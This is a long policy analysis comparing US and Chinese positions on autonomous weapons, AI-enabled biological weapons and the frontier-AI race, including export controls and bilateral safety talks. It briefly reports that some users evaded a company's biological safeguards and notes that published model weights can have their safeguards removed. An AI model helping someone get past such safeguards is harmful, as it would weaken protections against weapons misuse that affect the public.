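### What each government obtained in Geneva

The parties agreed on 21 November, a day late, to continue until 2028. The new mandate resembles the British, French and German plan in its legal form and the chair's plan in its length. The United States avoided a commitment to binding rules, but it got neither the five years it wanted nor a guarantee that the result would be non-binding.

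Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could also view it pessimistically. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. Nakamitsu's positive view has some basis, because "elaborate" at least implies that there will be a text. But the parties will also need consensus to adopt that text, so the governments that prevented negotiations in 2026 can still prevent a treaty in 2028.

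Russia's objection makes the American position harder to judge, because the United States never had to choose in public whether to block the chair's proposal. It had opposed a binding mandate in writing, and it might have blocked the proposal if Russia had not. It might also have given way at the last moment to avoid isolation, as it did on the five years.

China attracted much less attention. The press reports name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules but do not say that China resisted the mandate. The working paper from the previous November is the best guide to what China wanted. In it, China asked for the expert group to continue under its mandate, make substantive progress as soon as possible, and decide by consensus. At the United Nations in October 2026, China's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, called for stronger multilateral arms control, according to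 China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

The outcome gave China nearly everything in that working paper. The experts will continue their work under a deadline, and every state keeps its veto. China did not need to block anything, and it could go on supporting a treaty in principle. If it had wanted binding rules urgently, it could have joined the seven countries that proposed negotiations or publicly pressed the governments that opposed them.

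### The American argument and the replies to it

The United States' oldest argument is that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Under that law, an army may not attack civilians or use a weapon that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, whether a person or a computer chooses the target. The working paper of November 2026 added that autonomous weapons did not need new prohibitions because nobody had established that they were inherently indiscriminate or caused excessive injury.

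The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, disagrees. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users of such weapons probably will not know who or what they will hit. Suppose a commander launches a swarm at dawn against artillery in an empty valley, and two hours later a column of refugees enters the valley. The commander's assessment of the risk to civilians was reasonable at dawn but is now wrong, and nobody can call off the attack if the swarm has no recall link.

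An American lawyer could answer that the law already forbids this attack if the commander should have foreseen the refugees, and that the Pentagon's limits on time and area exist to prevent such cases. This is true, but each commander must still decide how many hours are too many. The dispute is therefore more about whether the law is precise enough than whether it applies. A treaty could set limits in advance, which would help most with armies that lack a careful review process and less with those that ignore existing law.

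The second American argument is that autonomy can save civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* notes that even lawful attacks kill civilians, so better technology could reduce deaths by more than the law requires. For example, a munition that disarms itself after missing its target will not kill a farmer years later. The 2026 working paper claimed that the appropriate use of autonomy could reduce risks to civilians "as compared to weapons without such capabilities".

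Human Rights Watch, by contrast, has warned that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and leave nobody accountable for a wrongful attack. Both claims can be true because they concern different weapons. A missile that recognises tanks is probably safer for a nearby village than an artillery barrage, but that does not mean a drone that targets people by their appearance is safer than a soldier.

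The American evidence is a good argument against banning autonomy in general, but few governments propose that. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The tank-seeking missile could remain legal under that rule. To rebut his proposal, the United States would have to show that the weapons he would ban also protect civilians, which its general claim about autonomy does not show.

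The United States has also argued that states do not agree on what they would be regulating. The State Department told the American defence publication Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate because basic disagreements remained. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that it had not considered a definition necessary for the experts' work, but that the lack of consensus about the weapons' characteristics was making governments' views of future outcomes diverge. In a guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024) called the insistence on a definition a "red herring" from states that do not want a treaty.

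Governments do disagree about the definition, as China's shows. That may not be a good reason to delay, though, because governments usually settle definitions during negotiations, and they have less reason to compromise on one before they know what rule will depend on it. China and the United States both cite the disagreement, and both would lose some freedom if it were resolved.

### Whether fear of cheating explains the refusal

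The argument most relevant to preferences is that a treaty would restrain only honest governments. According to Breaking Defense, the US feared that a formal treaty would hobble useful applications in the countries that complied. The 2026 paper made the milder point that non-binding rules would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not.

The Future of Life Institute replies that states agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War. These treaties show that rivals can negotiate, but not that they will comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Cheating on a limit for autonomous weapons might be even easier, because a drone that needs an operator's approval and one that does not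 may differ only in their software, which an army could change after the inspectors had left.

The fear that a rival would violate a treaty is reasonable, but it does not explain why the United States prefers a declaration. Such a rival would hardly keep a voluntary promise, and the declaration has no inspections either. The United States could accept this weakness because the declaration was based on the Pentagon's own policies, which it lost nothing by following even if no other country did.

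The two main American arguments also imply different preferences. A government that worries mainly about cheating might want mutual restraint if it could be sure its rival would comply, so it would have a reason to propose inspections, or at least to study them. A government that thinks autonomy wins battles and saves civilians would refuse a limit even if every state were certain to obey it. In the model, its benefit from the technology exceeds the harm, so the result tends towards deadlock unless it greatly fears its rival's weapons.

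The reported arguments of the November 2026 paper are mostly of the second kind, concerning the adequacy of existing law, the benefits of autonomy and the danger of hampering "responsible innovation". An American diplomat who feared cheating would have had little reason to hide it, since that argument blames Russia and China. The paper's emphasis is therefore modest evidence that better verification alone would not lead the United States to accept a broad ban. It is weaker evidence about a narrow ban, because the humanitarian benefits that Washington describes do not come from weapons that kill indiscriminately.

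States that want a treaty also have a weakness. The ICRC (2026) told the expert group in August that the group's text was good enough to start negotiations, but that a binding instrument would need several more elements to deal with the main problems. The 76 supporters had therefore agreed on where to begin, but not on the hardest questions about what to prohibit.

### The American and Chinese positions compared

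China would accept a legal ban on weapons that have all five of the characteristics in its definition, which hardly any army would want. The United States has accepted rules of conduct for every military use of AI but no new ban. The two positions sound very different in a UN debate but permit nearly the same things when applied to actual weapons.

| Weapon | China's proposed ban | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
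|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that chooses its targets and has an abort command | Permits it | Permits it after senior review |
| Swarm that chooses targets in a set area, with no recall link | Permits it | Permits it after senior review if it keeps to the intended time and area |
| Automatic air-defence gun on a warship | Permits it | Permits it, usually without senior review |
| Robot with all five characteristics | Prohibits it | It should fail the legal review |
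| The same robot with an abort function | Permits it | It should fail the legal review |

The American rules are stricter about the robot with an abort function, because they depend on whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, not on whether the weapon has every characteristic on a list. China's requirements for "acceptable" weapons are stricter about the swarm, because an operator would have to be able to suspend it at any time. But China leaves those requirements to each government, as the United States does with its own rules. Neither country has offered to accept an international rule that would take a useful weapon away from its forces.

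China gives up very little by supporting a treaty, because the treaty it describes would leave its weapons programmes alone and the United States and Russia have so far stopped anyone from negotiating a wider one. Refusing a treaty does more diplomatic harm to the United States, which appears on the list of about a dozen opponents. It has apparently been willing to accept this harm to prevent a precedent, even though China's version of the ban would probably not affect a single American weapon.

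The two positions could easily fit together. A treaty might prohibit the robot and leave everything else to national reviews, training and testing, which is a weak form of the two-tier approach that many other governments favour. China could sign it without giving up its swarms, and the United States could sign it without changing the 2023 directive. The two governments have not tried this, which suggests that the obstacle is something other than the weapons such a treaty would ban. Both may worry that a later conference could shorten the list of characteristics or turn the voluntary reviews into inspections. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit avoided this risk because it had no published text that anyone could later extend.

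## Keeping AI from helping to make biological weapons

The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, so neither would have to give up a weapon to restrain AI in biology. The treaty, in force since 1975, has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The newer question is what AI companies and DNA suppliers should do to stop other people, especially terrorists, from making such weapons.

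A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and keep the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on its own servers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that an AI-generated design has no practical use until somebody makes the physical DNA, so suppliers can also check who is ordering DNA and what the sequence is.

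Trust matters more than the earlier numerical example suggested, because a terrorist can download a model from any country whose companies publish one. In that example, a government would require safeguards if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. But the example assumed that each country's careless release added separately to the danger. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, a second one gives a terrorist little new. Suppose the harm from the government's own release then falls from 4 to 1. If both countries are careless, the outcome is now worth −3 to the government instead of −6, while holding back alone is still worth −7. The government must therefore be more than 80% sure that its rival will require safeguards before restraint is the better choice.

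### A treaty without inspectors

Unlike the main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) explains that the same equipment can make medicines and weapons, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Some experts have concluded that true verification may be impossible.

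Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol anyway, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. It remained reluctant about verification for more than two decades.

President Trump therefore surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, describes what followed. The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper on the idea when the Convention's working group met that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control,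 spoke at a lunchtime side event on 15 December, where he suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

Fluegel thought the speech was valuable even if the technical idea was weak, because a president who wanted to export American AI might put effort into a treaty that his predecessors had neglected. The hope was reasonable, but Fluegel already saw the commitment fading by early December 2025. The speech is weak evidence that the United States now wants verification. The president did not say what inspectors would be allowed to see, which was the main objection in 2001.

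Russia called the proposal "brilliant", then blocked the agenda of the meeting of the Convention's parties in December. China has long supported a binding protocol with verification, and repeated the demand jointly with Russia in 2021. But the parties decide by consensus, and because the United States has opposed the protocol, China has not had to admit the inspectors it asks for. Its support is therefore as hard to test as its support for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

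The working group has been trying since 2023 to agree on ways to strengthen the Convention. After its August 2026 session it had only five negotiating days left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. Delegates had made progress on a body to review scientific developments, but they still disagreed about states' right to restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the last session opened on 7 December with compliance and verification still under discussion. The December 2025 draft proposed only another working group to develop verification measures, some of them possibly binding, so even if states agreed to it, they would still have to negotiate the measures themselves.

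### American rules for DNA buyers

The United States has meanwhile acted at home. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance but also has a chapter on biosecurity. It calls for institutions with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that a centre in the Commerce Department would lead these tests in partnership with the developers. The Action Plan also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models.

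The White House issued the screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a government institute has tested, and report any orders that raise concern. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

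The penalties are serious, but privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, quotes several American experts on these limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would choose to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applied only in the United States and did not cover machines already in use. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and bills are before both chambers of Congress.

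The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service found that no federal law gave the government broad authority to regulate AI in biology. AI companies largely write their own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing biological and other risks. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models and reduce catastrophic risks. In September, Anthropic reported that some users had evaded its biological safeguards. It described these users as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm.

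Washington has thus imposed its firmest restraint on people who buy DNA, which places almost no burden on AI companies, and it did so without asking China to do the same. This suggests that screening is close to Harmony, since it inconveniences some researchers but protects Americans even if no other country adopts it. However, the long delay and the exemption for private buyers suggest that the government did not consider screening urgent.

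Such a rule may also spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep access to the American market, while Britain, the European Union and New Zealand pursue their own measures. A Chinese supplier that wanted to sell to American universities would then have a commercial reason to screen, regardless of the Chinese government's view of the policy.

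### Chinese law and guidance

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, prohibits biological weapons and classifies biotechnology research by risk. It also requires buyers to register any equipment or biological agents that appear on a control list, and it bars individuals from buying or owning these items. Later in 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Chinese and American researchers had worked out common biosecurity principles before chatbots became a major concern.

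China addressed AI more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 drafts under the internet regulator's guidance. The first version already said that developers must not train AI on sensitive data about biological weapons, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

The second version, from September 2025, described the danger in more detail, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (quoted in Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). TC260 feared that terrorists could acquire this knowledge through systems that retrieve documents while answering a question. Its main remedy was again to exclude sensitive data from training. This only partly addresses the danger, because a system can retrieve a document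 that was never in its training data.

Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly the following week, and the previous version had led to technical standards within China. If they are right, the passage on biological weapons is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a diplomatic speech. The framework is not binding, so the passage does not show how much officials would give up to act on that belief. China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control political content.

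TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and effectively preventing safety risks the starting point and goal. Its preface concentrates on automated cyberattacks, agents that act in the physical world, and AI that improves itself. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies did not have to follow the framework but regulators could use it as a yardstick.

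The table compares the two countries' measures.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Companies set their own safeguards, and the government tests some models in partnership with them | Non-binding guidance tells developers to exclude sensitive training data |
| Open weights | The government encourages publication | The government generally supports publication, with non-binding guidance on risks |
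| DNA and laboratory equipment | Federally funded buyers must use suppliers that screen orders | Buyers must register listed equipment and agents |

Neither government has a general rule that would stop a company from publishing a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the 2026 talks covered

The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Two months later, officials had announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The best public clue to the agenda came in September, before Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios).

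Bessent did not name biology in that statement, though AI-assisted biological weapons fit the phrase "shared risks" well and would naturally come up in a discussion of open weights. He might have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks, which had alarmed both governments since Anthropic released its Mythos model in April. He also wanted to avoid a "bifurcation" of the two countries' AI systems, which is as much a commercial aim as a safety one.

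The public record does not show whether the negotiators discussed biological weapons in New York or whether either side proposed a limit on open weights. It is also unclear whether the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up later that month will handle biological risk. Neither government has published an agreed list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold above which a company should withhold a model.

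Unofficial contacts provide more evidence of a shared concern, though the experts involved cannot commit their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US–China dialogue for seven years, discusses both sides' worries about AI-enabled biological and cyber risks. In February 2026, scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing met with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to discuss the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. The resulting report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), has a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb this misuse.

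### Why both governments might want safeguards

American and Chinese interests arguably align on this issue, because a terrorist's pathogen could kill people in both countries and neither government could count on gaining an advantage from an attack by a group outside its control. Rivals have cooperated on comparable problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites Chinese and American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. It also notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the United States was safer if its enemy's weapons were secure.

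Safeguards on public AI models could be in both governments' interest even if each suspected the other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. A state with a secret weapons programme could use a model without safeguards in its own laboratories and still require strict safeguards on every model available to the public. It would have little reason to want terrorists to have the same help.

### The cost of closing open models

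The main weakness of this argument is that safeguards could hurt China much more than the United States. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. A rule against publishing the most capable models would deprive Chinese companies of an important way to win users abroad and China of a diplomatic asset. *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that open weights make AI accessible to everyone instead of leaving it in the hands of corporate giants.

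In the earlier example, this could change China's ranking even if both governments agreed about the danger. If the benefit of releasing models without strict safeguards were 4 for China instead of 2, the issue would become a prisoner's dilemma for Beijing while remaining an assurance game for Washington. China would still prefer both countries using strict safeguards to neither using them, but it would gain by releasing models without them while American companies held back. If the benefit were above 8, China would prefer that neither country use them. These figures are also invented, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows which case is closest to its view.

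Chinese policy so far suggests that Beijing wants to reduce the risk without giving up open models. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 recognised that published models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed only to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to another. The 2026 version, according to Wen's interviewer, prohibits certain conduct when people download and use open-source models, but such a rule is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

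This may help explain why China prefers to exclude dangerous training data. Users can stop a published model from refusing requests more easily than they can add knowledge it never learned. Excluding the data might therefore let companies keep publishing their models. But it also makes the models less useful for science, since some of the same knowledge is useful in medicine. China Daily noted in its coverage of the 2025 framework that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include such foundational knowledge.

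Withholding only models above a biological risk threshold would require China to give up less than a general ban on open weights would, although how much less depends on how closely biological ability follows general capability. Compliance would also be relatively easy to check, because foreign testers can examine a published model but not a drone's software or a nuclear command system. But if the testers found a dangerous model, they could not recall it. The United States would only endanger itself by publishing one in return, so it would have to respond in some other way, such as by restricting trade.

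The United States has not resolved this conflict either. It encourages open-weight models at home, so if it asked China to withhold its best ones, China could fairly reply that the United States had not imposed the same rule on American companies.

### Suspicion of the other side's laboratories

Each government is also suspicious of the other's biological research. The State Department has repeatedly questioned China's compliance with the Convention, while Chinese officials have demanded explanations about Fort Detrick, an American military research centre, and about American-supported laboratories abroad. In his UN speech, immediately before proposing AI verification, Trump blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", an apparent reference to the theory that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory.

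Some American biosecurity rules treat Chinese partners differently. A July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research generally permits purely computational work, including the development of software that could help design new biological agents, but forbids it when an entity of concern is involved. Such entities include those from countries of concern, and the administration counts China as one of these countries. The Congressional Research Service also reports that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to block users from certain regions as well as dangerous uses. Both restrictions may be justified, because a partner can pass knowledge on to a weapons programme. But a Chinese scientist who was refused access would find it hard to tell whether the refusal was meant to prevent biological weapons or to slow Chinese biotechnology.

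Beijing already makes this complaint about AI safety more generally. When American companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering". China has long made similar objections to export controls. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution that called for fewer restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes, and the United States voted against it. The dispute over transfers in the Convention's working group is about the same question. China can want to keep AI from helping terrorists and still reject safeguards that let Washington decide which Chinese researchers may use AI.

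### What rivals could share

Cooperation on biological safeguards could reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety by asking whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage. They judged research on verification methods and shared protocols less difficult than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. They compared only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so the safest area may not be the most useful.

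Evaluations of AI models' biological abilities are especially hard to share, even though both governments need them. A realistic test may reveal what a state's experts consider dangerous or how far their research has advanced. It may also include techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and someone could use its score to make a model more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals concentrate on less sensitive evaluations. They mention early work on testing environments that keep test data private, which might eventually let one country test another's model without revealing the questions.

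Chow's report shows why both sides might be cautious. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, recommended AI talks partly because they would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps learn how to exploit them. That may be a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to reveal as little as possible.

Shared protocols avoid much of this problem because they mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for reporting incidents and securing model weights, and agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also discuss methods for checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. These methods might help check compliance with China's rule against sensitive training data, although proving that a developer left something out is harder than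 confirming that it used a known file.

The two governments could start with a rule requiring companies to test models for biological risk before publishing their weights, and to report serious incidents to their own authorities. Each country could keep its tests secret, and Chinese companies could continue to publish models that passed. The rule would be easy to keep until a company had a commercially valuable model that failed the test. The company's government, whether Chinese or American, would then have to choose between keeping the agreement and allowing the release.

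## Frontier capability: the search for a lead

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit how capable its most advanced AI models may become. When American AI companies called for slower development in 2026, both governments rejected the idea. The two governments have, however, agreed to discuss the risks and warn each other of serious incidents.

### The American case for staying ahead

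In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore proposes to remove regulations, build data centres and power plants faster, and export packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

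Two rivals cannot both be dominant, so the plan implies a high value on leading, which is *a* in the model. But many of the promised benefits, such as faster scientific research, belong to *g* because they would reach Americans even if China had equally good models. If these benefits are large enough, the United States would prefer a race over a halt even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

Curi and Caputo reported in September 2026 that the race with China had led the administration to reject the companies' calls to slow down. A race is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a poor reason to refuse to slow down together with the rival.

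Trump could have proposed a joint limit when Xi visited the White House on 24 September, but he said beforehand that he expected no moves towards guardrails and wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His reason was to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He apparently saw even a mutual limit as a threat to the lead, although a halt at present levels could have preserved it.

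A president might think this because he expected to pull further ahead, or because he thought American companies would obey a limit more faithfully than Chinese ones. Good inspections could make an agreement acceptable to a president who distrusted China, but not to one who was confident of a growing lead. Trump spoke of leadership, so his remarks are fairly good evidence that he would choose a lead over mutual restraint. They are weaker evidence that he would choose an even race over restraint, since he does not seem to expect an even race.

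Treasury Secretary Bessent has a defensive argument for the same policy. He called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. The argument is strongest against this threat, because if an American model can find the flaws in widely used software six months before a Chinese model can, the software's makers have six months to fix them. But the lead helps only if it lasts longer than the repairs take, and hospitals and utilities can take years to update their systems.

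The argument is weaker for biology, because six months' warning of what a model can do is not enough time to develop and stockpile vaccines. It does not apply to accidents with America's own models, and rushing makes those accidents more likely. Chinese officials could also use the same argument to justify overtaking the United States, and each country's efforts to protect itself would then give the other a reason to move faster.

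### Chip controls and the trade they interrupt

The United States can also keep its lead by slowing China down. Developing and running frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to them since October 2022. But Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centres, because the controls covered shipping the hardware, not using it remotely.

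A new rule closed much of this gap. The department filed it on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such customers. Data centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

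The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad for modest projects, but a data centre would need a licence to train their largest models.

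The department also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Some American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.

These controls are better evidence of a preference than a speech about dominance, because they cost American companies sales. They also aim directly at a US lead. A government that wanted mutual restraint could offer China more chips in return for limits on Chinese models. The department made no such offer when it announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It said only that the rule would stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

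The US government also weighs its lead against trade, however. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 belongs to an older generation than Nvidia's best chips but was much more powerful than anything the company could previously sell in China. In November 2026 it was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, which Bessent attributed to Trump's "very firm line".

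Some supporters of these sales argue that they help the US lead, because Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. But Trump has also acknowledged a motive unrelated to the lead. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that he suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed some export restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that he said he understood both sides. The restrictions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised the delay a week earlier. The Commerce Department then announced the November rule and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

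The president would rather have the lead than any limit on AI, but he may still give up part of that lead for soybean sales and calm relations with China. Legislators, who do not have to negotiate with Xi, would give up less. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

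The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration prefers that the world use American technology, so it wants a lead in market share as well as in capability. These goals can conflict, because American laboratories cannot use chips that are sold abroad.

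### Whether China wants a lead, parity or independence

When China's foreign ministry rebuffed the American companies in September 2026, it also called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", Curi and Caputo reported. Trump said China also wanted to leave the technology alone. But Xi urged safeguards during the same visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Safeguards that keep AI under human control need not make it less capable, however, and the two governments gave the same answer on a slowdown.

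China could want to lead in AI, to match the United States, or merely to stop depending on it.

| Aim | What matters most to China | A limit it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | Being ahead of the United States | A freeze, once it was ahead |
| Parity | Not being behind | A ceiling that both countries could reach |
| Independence | Making its own chips and models | A limit that gave no other country control over its supplies |

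All three aims give China a reason to reject a halt now. In the earlier numerical example for frontier capability, mutual development is worth 2 and mutual restraint 0. If China attached no value to leading, *a* would fall from 6 to 0, but these two payoffs would stay the same, even if it also minded lagging much less. The ordinary benefits of AI would be enough to make it prefer the race, so its rejection of a slowdown is not evidence that it wants to dominate.

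China's published plans support more than one reading. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, which sounds like seeking a lead. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts more weight on independence. In October 2025, the Communist Party's leaders adopted recommendations for that plan, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other core technologies, and for the spread of AI throughout the economy.

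A country can pursue self-reliance as a step towards leadership, but self-reliance sometimes requires a government to accept weaker technology for a while. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, in which he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that wanted only the best models as soon as possible would buy the H200 while developing its own chips. Passing up good foreign chips to give domestic manufacturers a market makes more sense if independence is the priority.

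This evidence comes from an American official with an interest in showing that the sales did little harm. Orders may also have been low because, until November, Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia, perhaps including better ones than the H200. If orders stay low now that the United States has restricted the rentals, the preference for independence will be much clearer.

In diplomacy, China presents itself as an opponent of anyone's dominance. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Opposing a rival's monopoly is easy, and China has been less principled about its own. It dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, and restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and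 the US agree* (2026).

China's current goal seems best described as independence. That goal explains the few H200 orders and the emphasis of the five-year plan, and the chip controls have made it more urgent. It is unclear whether China would be content with independence or parity once it had them, because a country that is behind has no chance to turn down a lead. The Chinese companies that publish their best models' weights give away some of their advantage, but they might stop if they were ahead.

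What Washington could offer depends on whether China wants parity or independence. If China wants parity, it might accept a shared limit on capability somewhat above its present level, but if it wants independence, it might be more interested in relief from export controls. In either case, it would not accept a freeze that preserved the American lead. A limit enforced through American control of chips would be especially unattractive because it would make permanent the dependence that China is trying to end.

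### What the two governments have agreed

Their agreements so far concern communication. After the Beijing summit, the two sides reached three further stages by the end of November.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What one or both governments announced |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | A new round of talks on AI safety |
| 20 September | New York | A first AI dialogue, held during trade talks |
| 25–26 September | Washington | A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |
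| 19 November | Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", by Trump's account |

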